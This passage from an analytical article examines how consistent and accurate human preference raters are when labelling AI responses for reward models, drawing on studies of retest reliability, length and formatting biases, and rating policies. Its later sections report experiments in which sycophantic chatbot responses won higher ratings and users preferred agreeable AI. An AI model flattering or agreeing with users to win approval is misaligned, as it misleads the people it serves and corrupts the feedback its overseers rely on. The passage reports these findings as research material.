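The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants saw two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with such facts and one without. They said which they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons with their earlier choices hidden, and favoured the same answer in 51.

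If lapses are independent and equally likely each time, each judgment departed from the person's stable choice 20% of the time. A majority of three judgments is wrong about the stable choice only if at least two of them are lapses, which has a probability of $3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3$, or about 10%. For a majority of five, the figure is about 6%. The same calculation gives different results for strong and weak preferences:

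| First answer | Same side on repeat | Lapse rate, one judgment | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 20% | 10% | 6% |

Strong preferences were steadier, as expected, though a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The researchers used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model. Developers who record only which response a rater preferred lose an easily collected sign of how steady that preference is.

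Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 57% to 77%, which corresponds to lapse rates from 32% down to 13%. The real uncertainty is greater because all the data came from ten people.

Some of the 24 mismatches may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals, since the scale included "about the same". If half were, the lapse rate among the remaining comparisons would be only 11%. Ties are a common source of mismatch between different raters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of differing verdicts were between a tie and a preference for one side.

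The researchers selected pairs of answers that differed substantially in content, and people might waver more on answers that are nearly alike. Some queries were also tied to a particular moment, such as when to work on a presentation due the next day, and a person could reasonably want a different answer three days later.

The same 68% could also arise without any lapses. Suppose people had a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. They would repeat all of their firm choices and half of their random ones, for a total of 68%. In that case, averaging would not help, because most pairs would have no stable choice to recover.

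Even three judgments of each pair could not distinguish these two explanations, since both predict that all three will match on 52% of pairs. Four judgments could, because they would split two against two on 24% of pairs under the random-choice explanation, compared with 15% if every judgment has a 20% lapse rate.

The difference also affects how accurate a reward model can be. The paper's model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But lapses can affect both judgments in a retest, whereas they affect only the rater's label when it is compared with a model's prediction. With a lapse rate of 15%, a model that correctly predicted everyone's stable choices would match about 85% of the labels. The limit would be as low as 73.9% only if all the inconsistency came from pairs on which people chose at random.

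### Inconsistent scores in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels reflect no preference at all. They looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets, both of which use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings, and they counted two scores from the same person as inconsistent if the scores for two similar prompts, or for the responses to them, differed by at least 15 points.

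By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median inconsistency rate per person was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include, and the overall rate was 54.9% in a much wider pool of pairs.

These rates probably overstate how inconsistent raters are, because many of the pairs were not true repeats. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses, and a rater may be right to score different responses differently. The PluriHarms figures come from just seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other.

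They also report a stricter count that allows for this. It includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between the others. By this count, 78 of 673 pairs of ratings (11.6%) are inconsistent.

The clearest evidence is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person scored the same model's identical response to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories:

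| Category | What the score reflects | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread response or a misunderstood task | 4 | Fix the form or screen raters |
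| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | 1 | Use for training |

In a typical example of a constructed preference, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. The answer may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

The 44 cases cannot show how often raters waver, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. Their classification of the cases is also uncertain, because they made it after seeing the scores and based it largely on the type of content. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could see no basis for a preference.

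These cases could also arise because a person's use of the scale changes while their preference stays the same. They might use 50 to mean "nothing wrong with it" on one day and 100 to mean the same on another, yet prefer the friendly greeting to a rude one on both days. A developer could avoid this problem by asking raters to compare two responses.

### Inconsistency and milder harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent people gave milder harm ratings, using a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the average variance of random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

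People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people with ratios above it, and a person's ratio correlated at −0.65 with their mean harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that errors from inconsistency push harm ratings in a permissive direction instead of canceling out.

However, this measure uses no repeated items. A person who rates everything about self-harm as dangerous will have a lower ratio, and probably a higher average rating, than someone who distinguishes requests for help from requests for methods. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts, which is part of their rating policy.

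The same caution applies to the paper's finding that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters at a time and used a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

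The dataset has no independent measure of harm, so we can't tell whether a changed verdict is a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model. The simulation does show that a panel of five can reach different verdicts on the same prompt depending on which kind of rater it includes.

Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the simpler explanation for all these results, that raters were careless. They point out that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent a person was, so a developer could not use a questionnaire to screen out inconsistent raters.

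### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

People can also lose track of a choice within seconds of making it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to each compare 20 pairs of AI responses. After half the choices, the site showed the chosen response alone and asked for a written reason. On four trials per person, it secretly showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

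Workers failed to detect 91.0% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One worker chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The site then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate". The method comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of swaps.

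Wu sees the result as evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them. But nobody in the experiment judged the same pair twice, and the swap came after the choice, so the result does not measure retest reliability. A worker with a firm preference could have missed a swap through inattention, or because both texts were unfamiliar and on the same subject. Workers also had little reason to suspect the site, and some may have noticed the swap but preferred not to contradict the people paying them.

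Some of Wu's data support these other explanations. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly wrote that the response was not the one they had chosen, so a worwho only criticized the response did not count. Some workers who did not object gave reasons that described their original choice instead of the text on the screen. Eleven people reported at least one swap, and another nine reported none but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so 40% of participants showed some awareness.

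Wu argues that these distinctions do not matter to a developer, because a worker who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same false label in the data as one who does not notice. That would be true if rating platforms swapped people's answers, but ordinary platforms record the worker's original click as the label, and the worker might give the same answer if asked again.

A better test would be to show workers the same pair again after the swap. Wu cites earlier experiments with faces in which the swap influenced people's later choices. A similar shift with AI responses would suggest that the original preferences were weak. Many probably were, since the workers' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

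The experiment more clearly implies that a developer cannot use written reasons to confirm that a label reflects a real preference, because people can give a fluent and specific reason for a choice they did not make.

### Which judgments are steadier

Some judgments of AI text are steadier than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. They first rated overall similarity, then returned a day later to rate similarity of meaning and of form. In each round, each annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the two responses in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between.

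Raters gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. Random choices among the five ratings would match exactly 20% of the time and be within one point 52% of the time.

The lowest of these results, 16 of 24, is 67%, about the same as the 68% for preferences in the memory study. But it is harder to match by chance on five ratings than on two sides. If 0 stands for chance and 1 for perfect consistency, the similarity ratings score 0.58 and the preferences 0.36. (This assumes that all five ratings were equally common. If they were not, chance agreement would be higher and the 0.58 lower.)

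Part of the difference may come from timing. Qiu and colleagues repeated items within one session, so annotators may have remembered some answers, while participants in the memory study saw repeated items three days later. The tasks also differed. Qiu and colleagues' annotators rated similarity, which is a property of the two texts and does not depend on what the rater needs that day. Their guidelines defined every point on the scale and gave three worked examples, whereas participants in the memory study had only their own preference to go by.

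Asking about one thing at a time may also help. Annotators' separate ratings of meaning and form were slightly more consistent between rounds than their overall ratings, which required them to combine the two. The difference is too small to be sure of, and the annotators had already seen the pairs by the second round.

A rater can be consistent on one question about a text and inconsistent on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, the divisions fell in much the same places, but the labels differed in every myth. If this carries over to agent transcripts, a rater might reliably identify where a run changed course but not what kind of error occurred.

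Raters also seem to be more consistent on clear cases than on difficult ones. In PluriHarms, 5% of raters changed their ratings by more than 30 points between two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% between two equivalent requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found human judgments less consistent on harder items, though different people judged the two versions of each comparison, so some of the inconsistency reflects differences between raters.

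Developers should expect raters to repeat their own judgments fairly reliably on obvious breaches of a written rule, but less reliably on borderline breaches or when comparing two good answers with different strengths. The last two cases are likely to become more common as models improve.

### When averaging helps

Averaging works best when a rater has a stable judgment and the lapses around it are independent. If one judgment has a retest reliability of $r_{tt}$, the average of $k$ independent judgments has a reliability of

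$$\frac{k\,r_{tt}}{1+(k-1)\,r_{tt}}$$

If a rater has a retest reliability of 0.64 and an achievement of 0.40, averaging four of their judgments of the same item raises reliability to 0.88 and achievement to 0.47. No number of repeats can raise achievement above 0.50, which is how well the rater's stable judgments predict the criterion.

For choices between two responses, a developer can get the majority of three judgments without collecting all three each time. If the first two agree, the third cannot change the result, so it is needed only when they differ. With 68% agreement, this takes an average of 2.32 judgments per pair of responses.

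Repeated judgments by one person are rarely independent. If a rater's lapses correlate at 0.5 across judgments, averaging five judgments removes only 40% of the variance the lapses cause, compared with 80% if they are independent. A rater who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it will appear perfectly reliable but add no information. Longer intervals between judgments reduce this problem. Using different raters avoids it and also averages out their individual biases, but not the biases they share.

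Averaging also fails when something in the task pushes most judgments the same way. Wu distinguishes random noise from preferences shaped by framing for this reason. PluriHarms has an example of each. When raters scored two equivalent questions about how to reverse-engineer an app, 22% of them changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out and the average only went from 48.2 to 49.3. On the two reactor requests, which Ghafouri and colleagues say also differed only in wording, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7.

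About 90 people rated both reactor requests, and adding more raters would not have closed the gap. A developer would have to collect ratings under several wordings and average them. The developer would also have to vary the order in which two responses appear on the screen and average those ratings.

If a rater has no stable choice, the majority of five judgments is as random as a single judgment, though it looks more authoritative. Keeping the count is better than recording only the winner, because a response that wins three times out of five is a much weaker favourite than one that wins all five. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. Offering a tie option also gives raters an alternative to guessing.

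When a rater wavers between two reasonable readings of a question, the average of the ratings may match neither reading. The answer about Kanye West scored 87 on one occasion and 54 on the other, and the average of 70.5 does not show whether the answer was balanced or evasive. Asking separately whether the response was fair and whether it answered the user would be more informative.

Averaging can reduce accuracy if most judgments are wrong. In Kaufman and Murali's study, only 10% of programmers noticed the faulty assertion about values shared by two lists. If three of these programmers voted independently, the majority would catch the fault less than 3% of the time.

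## Which features raters reward

To correct a mistake that most raters share, a developer needs to know which features of a response those raters reward. Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that raters' own explanations are not enough to identify these features, but an analyst can infer the rating policy from the ratings.

### How to recover a rating policy

The analyst first measures the features of each response. Length can be measured by counting words, formatting by counting headings and list items, and refusal by counting phrases such as "I cannot provide". The analyst should fix these definitions before looking at any ratings, because anyone who tries enough definitions will find some that fit the ratings by luck.

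The regression should then compare only responses to the same prompt. Hard questions may draw long answers and low ratings, which would make raters seem to dislike length even if they all liked it. Subtracting the prompt's average from each cue and each rating removes this problem. Suppose a rater reads three answers to the same prompt, with lengths of 40, 60 and 80 words, and rates them 50, 55 and 75. After subtraction, the lengths are −20, 0 and 20 and the ratings are −10, −5 and 15, so the best-fitting line rises by 0.625 points per word.

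With several cues, the rating of response $j$ to prompt $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k x_{ijk} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the responses to the same prompt have in common, and $\beta_k$ is the weight on cue $k$. Dividing each cue by its standard deviation makes the weights comparable. A weight measures only the association between a cue and the ratings. If longer answers also contain better examples and the analyst has not recorded the examples, the weight on length will include the effect of the examples.

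### Twelve features and 29,347 responses

Chen, Zheng and Zhu applied this method to the PRISM dataset in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. The 1,396 participants each held about six conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models and controls for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

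In a survey before the conversations, participants said how important seven attributes, such as being factual or safe, were to them. Chen and colleagues designed seven features to match those attributes and added five that were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, refusal language, positive sentiment and validation phrases. The weights are in rating points per standard deviation of the feature.

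| Feature | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | 5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between response and prompt | 3.69 |
| Refusal language | Phrases that decline, or mention being an AI | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | List, heading and bold lines | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Freedom from cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater | Similarity in meaning to the rater's self-description | 0.83 |
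| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.65 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | Score from a word-based sentiment model | 0.19 |
| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" | 0.09 |
| Lexical diversity | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Caution markers | Warnings and advice to consult a professional | 0.05 |

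Length had the largest weight in participants' ratings, although they were not asked about it. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, but caution markers had almost no weight.

The features leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Together with the model and screen position, they explain 25.6% of the variation within conversations, compared with 19.5% for model and position alone. $R_s$ for the participants as a group is therefore about 0.51, the square root of 0.256. Individual participants could still be consistent, since a single set of weights fits badly when people want different things.

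The weights also depend on the situation. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the length weight fell to 1.84. The responses date from late 2023 and had a median length of 57 words, so the results may not apply to the multi-page answers of current models.

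A linear weight can also miss a nonlinear relationship. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged whether AI answers to reasoning questions were correct. When an answer was wrong, the estimated chance that a participant would notice was 54% for medium-length answers, 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. A linear weight on length would largely miss this pattern. But only seven of the answers were wrong, so one or two easily spotted errors in medium-length answers could have produced it.

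### What makes an answer seem factual

After each conversation, PRISM participants rated the answer they had liked best on the same seven attributes. Chen and colleagues used these ratings to see which features went with each attribute. Participants rated the preferred answer as more factual and informative when it was longer than its rivals (standardised weight 0.09). Informational density, the feature designed to match that attribute, had a weight of 0.01. Lists and headings went with higher ratings for helpfulness (0.07) and creativity (0.06).

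This is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems, because the survey asked about "factual and informative" responses together, and a longer answer usually contains more information. A count of numbers and capitalised words is also a crude measure of substance, since a false date counts as much as a true one. The result does show that length affects raters' scores for an attribute even when they are asked about that attribute by name.

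### Do raters know what they reward?

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who call an attribute important also reward it more. The answer depended on how they measured the attribute, and they tried three ways:

- A text proxy is the single feature designed to match the attribute, such as informational density for factuality.
- A lens composite combines all twelve features, weighted by how well they predict participants' impressions of the attribute.
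- An aggregate profile is the average impression that other participants had of the model that wrote the response.

When a participant's stated importance for an attribute rose by one standard deviation, the estimated weight rose by an average across attributes of 0.00 rating points for text proxies, 0.33 for lens composites and 0.85 for aggregate profiles.

Participants who prized an attribute favoured models that other people saw as strong on it, a pattern that an analyst with only the text proxies would have missed. When Chen and colleagues deliberately paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average effect fell from 0.93 (for the profiles analysed alone) to −0.06. Participants therefore seem to have some insight into which impressions they reward, but little can be inferred from their priorities about the cues behind those impressions. Someone who prizes factuality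 may be rewarding answers that seem factual partly because they are long.

Part of the difference between the measures may be statistical. A profile averages many people's impressions, which reduces noise, while the lens composites predicted individual impressions only weakly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12.

Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation of such requests, but their relative priorities across the seven attributes did not detectably predict this weight. A developer who wants to know whether a rater likes long answers should therefore ask about length rather than helpfulness. Written instructions may not show what raters reward either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) cites earlier research that found a similar gap between organisations' guidelines and their practitioners' decisions.

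Participants differed in how much they rewarded length. The standard deviation of their individual weights was 0.17, compared with an average weight of 0.23 on the same scale. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The data are too limited to identify these people. Each participant gave only about 21 ratings, and weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at about 0.02. Identifying individual raters with a bias towards length would require far more ratings from each of them.

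### Features learned from the data

A hand-written list of features can contain only what the analyst thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, WIMHF, that finds the features automatically. It converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features that describe these differences, about four of which are active for any one pair.

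A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results match the feature's values. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the features that mattered in four of them, with the change in win rate in percentage points:

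| Dataset | Rewarded | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF | Advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Complying with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

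LMArena's voters and HH-RLHF's annotators prefer opposite kinds of responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusals and found that the refusals were correct, while the other response often contained unsafe content. LMArena's visitors write their own prompts, so a vote against a refusal may accurately record what the visitor wanted. Treating that vote as a judgment about safety is an error, however, and a reward model trained on such votes can learn to penalise correct refusals.

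The responses that raters see also limit what a dataset can show. If every response is polite, the ratings cannot show how much raters value politeness. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions for starting conversations about values, but they produced the responses differently. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, which differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with different values, so its answers differed more in content.

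Learned features also have gaps. They leave out the prompt, so they cannot represent whether an answer is relevant to it. Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators were probably penalising irrelevance when they marked down answers about sustainability. In one example, an answer recommends thrift shops to someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. A political objection to sustainability seems less likely, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

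The method also reveals little about how raters weigh correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, because correctness might dominate those choices and embeddings probably do not capture it. Chen and colleagues' features do not include correctness either. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the learned features scored 0.67 on average at predicting choices, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the full text. The features may miss some of the substance that a developer most wants raters to notice.

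Raters' written explanations partly matched the learned features. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four inactive features chosen at random. The comparison ignored direction, so an explanation praising lists counted as a match even if the feature was avoiding lists. Raters can often name a relevant feature, but this test does not show that they know how much it influenced them.

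### Assertiveness and agreement with the user

An assertive tone could make a wrong answer attractive to raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers' quality scores correlated at 0.68 with other crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness. Among the specific errors that crowdworkers marked, refusals lowered quality scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

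The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in ordinary ones. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. This comes close to a test of matching, and the crowdworkers used this cue in the wrong direction. However, the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims, and the researchers who checked the responses had expected the bias.

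In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a model's explanations of its answers to questions with known answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They gave higher estimates when the explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure", and when it was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave a correct answer a higher estimate than an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

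Trusting confident wording can be reasonable when the wording matches the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only such cases, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They used the cue in the same way throughout, but in these cases it carried information. A developer can therefore correct some rater errors by making the cue more valid instead of retraining the rater.

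People can prefer responses that agree with them even when those responses are no more truthful, according to 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues that Naveed and Fain cite. Later experiments measured the effect directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic responses to accounts of personal conflicts raised ratings of response quality by 0.63 points, from about 4.9. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

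The newest evidence suggests that people penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. Participants found the "objective" version less respectful and satisfying than the others. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the model with no special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. The near-zero weight on validation phrases in PRISM fits this result, since stock praise such as "great question" also adds flattery to an ordinary answer.

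When a simulated user pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time and the ordinary version 59.6%. Participants still rated the objective version less trustworthy. They were not answering factual questions, so they had little chance to see the difference in accuracy. The objective version may also have been blunter, and the experiment cannot separate dislike of its tone from dislike of being contradicted.

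### Why weights alone do not show matching

PRISM's ratings describe the right side of the lens. They show that participants rewarded length, but PRISM has no independent record of which answers were accurate, so nobody can calculate $G$ from them, and a weight of 5.56 could be too high, too low or in the wrong direction.

Other studies measure how length relates to accuracy, which is part of the left side of the lens model. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), about 94.5% of a model's claims were correct in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. For descriptions of facts, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also reports that incorrect answers tend to be longer. Length therefore seems to be a weak sign of lower accuracy, at least when accuracy means the share of claims that are true.

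Length becomes a good sign if the criterion is instead the number of true claims. If a biography makes one claim for every five words, the 100-word version has about 19 true claims and 1 false one, while the 500-word version has about 90 true claims and 10 false ones. A reader who wants to learn as much as possible might reasonably prefer the longer version, though one who plans to copy it into an encyclopaedia might not.

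An analyst should not combine these results with PRISM's weights to calculate $G$. The two come from different models and prompts, and length may predict accuracy differently across responses from several models than across responses from one model told to write more.

### A design that would measure matching

Measuring matching on factual accuracy requires the truth, the cues and the ratings for the same responses. The sampling and fact-checking can follow the procedure for estimating $R_e$, with several responses to each prompt and fact-checkers who cannot see the ratings. Raters then score factual accuracy under their normal conditions, and each should score at least 200 responses if the analyst wants to estimate individual policies. The cues should include some that take effort to check, such as whether a cited source supports the claim. After subtracting each prompt's averages, the analyst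 fits the two regressions and correlates their predictions on held-out responses.

A separate group of raters could score the same responses for overall quality. If their $G$ for accuracy is lower than that of raters asked to judge accuracy, asking specifically about accuracy improves the weights raters give to each feature.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows why a known criterion matters, although its judges were language models deciding whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple word statistics separated the two kinds of text well, but the models often ranked them in the wrong order. A judge who uses valid cues backwards has a negative $G$. Without the true labels, the models' answers would have looked like an ordinary rating policy.

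For a numerical example, suppose an analyst records length and supported citations, which are uncorrelated within prompts. In standardised units, the share of true claims depends on length with a weight of −0.1 and on citations with a weight of 0.5. The rater uses weights of 0.6 and 0.3. Matching is the sum of the products of the weights, divided by the size of each set:

$$G=\frac{(-0.1)(0.6)+(0.5)(0.3)}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.5^2}\,\sqrt{0.6^2+0.3^2}}=\frac{0.09}{0.51\times0.67}\approx0.26$$

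The table compares this rater with one who is equally consistent but ignores length. The last row keeps the original rater and changes the criterion to the amount of true information, which depends on length and citations, each with a weight of 0.4. The residual correlation $C$ is zero in every row.

| Rater's weights on length and citations | Criterion | $G$ | $r_a$ | Correct choices in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
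| 0.6 and 0.3 | Share of claims that are true | 0.26 | 0.09 | 53% |
| 0 and 0.67 | Share of claims that are true | 0.98 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | Amount of true information | 0.95 | 0.36 | 62% |

A rater who overweights length does little better than chance at picking the more accurate answer, but the same weights are nearly ideal for picking the more informative one. If accuracy is the goal, developers could tell raters how length relates to accuracy in the responses they see. Such information has helped judges in other fields use cues better.

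### When rewarding length or format is an error

When a label is supposed to record a fact, a preference for longer responses is an error to the extent that length does not predict that fact. Whether the preference is an error depends on the developer's instructions if raters are supposed to apply them, as with HelpSteer3-Preference's rule on length.

If the label is meant to record what people like, rewarding length can be correct. PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers also rewarded length less, which suggests that the weight on length partly reflects a real preference. Formatting is often a matter of taste too. In Community Alignment, annotators chose lists over paragraphs on average, and one explained that a list made a cycling route easier to follow. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A developer who averages these votes will give lists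 to everyone, including people who prefer paragraphs.

In Naveed and Fain's experiment, a participant who found the objective version less satisfying was reporting their own experience, so they could hardly be wrong. A rating of trustworthiness can be mistaken, though, because whether an assistant deserves trust depends partly on how often it is right.

A developer can separate raters' tastes from their errors by presenting the same claims as a list and as prose. One group of raters says which version they prefer, and another says which is more accurate. Because the claims are identical, any consistent difference in the accuracy ratings is an error, while a difference in preferences may only reflect how people like to read. Length is harder to test this way because shortening an answer usually removes some of its claims. The developer could instead add sentences that only repeat what the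 answer already says, then check whether raters find the padded version more accurate.

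## What agreement between raters shows

Measuring raters' accuracy requires known answers, which developers seldom have, so they usually report how much raters agree with one another. Low agreement can mean that raters want different things from a response, or that they want the same thing but judge it inconsistently. The lens model can separate these explanations because it can compare two raters in the same way that it compares a rater with the truth.

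### Two raters and no criterion

An analyst can put a second rater's judgments in the place of the criterion and derive the equation as before. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two raters' judgments,

$$r_{12} = G\,R_{s1}\,R_{s2} + C\sqrt{1-R_{s1}^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_{s2}^2}$$

Here $G$ is the match between the two rating policies, and $R_{s1}$ and $R_{s2}$ are the raters' linear consistencies. $C$ is positive if both raters respond to something the analyst did not record, such as a wrong date. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) leaves out the $C$ term because it is usually small, so agreement is roughly the product of the other three.

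Suppose two people rate chatbot replies to users in distress. The replies differ in two unrelated features, whether they refer the user to professional help and how warm they are. One rater gives referral four times the weight of warmth, and the other does the reverse. Their matching is

$$G=\frac{4\times1+1\times4}{\sqrt{4^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+4^2}}=\frac{8}{17}\approx0.47$$

If $C$ is zero, two raters with a $G$ of 0.47 and an $R_s$ of 0.8 each have an agreement of $0.47\times0.8\times0.8$, or 0.30. Two raters who weight the features identically, so that $G$ is 1, but have an $R_s$ of only 0.55 each have nearly the same agreement, $1\times0.55\times0.55$, which also rounds to 0.30.

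Extra ratings affect the two pairs differently. The table shows how closely the raters' averages agree when each rater judges every reply several times, assuming that all the variation in ratings the cues don't explain comes from random lapses.

| Judgments of each reply per rater | Steady raters, different policies | Unsteady raters, same policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
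| 20 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Collecting more ratings is the right way to improve agreement in the unsteady pair. The steady pair's agreement can't exceed 0.47 however many ratings they give, so someone has to decide how much referral and warmth should count.

Averaging the steady raters' scores still requires that decision. If harm depends equally on the two features and on nothing else, each rater has an achievement of 0.69 and their average has 0.85. But if harm depends only on referral, the rater who favours referral has an achievement of 0.78, while the average has only 0.60.

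An analyst can find out which case applies by fitting each rater's policy and having every rater judge some items twice. Inconsistency alone can keep agreement low. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time, and two people with identical preferences and that level of consistency would agree with each other only 68% of the time.

High agreement can also hide a conflict. If warm replies usually contain a referral, so that the two features correlate at 0.8, the steady raters' $G$ rises to 0.92 and their agreement to 0.59, although neither rater has changed policy. The conflict would reappear if a new model wrote warm replies without referrals.

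In laboratory experiments, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that people who discussed their judgments brought their policies closer together but applied the new policies less consistently, so they disagreed almost as much as before. If raters did the same, a developer who looked only at agreement would conclude that the discussion had failed, when the raters may just have needed practice with their new policies.

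### What the agreement statistics count

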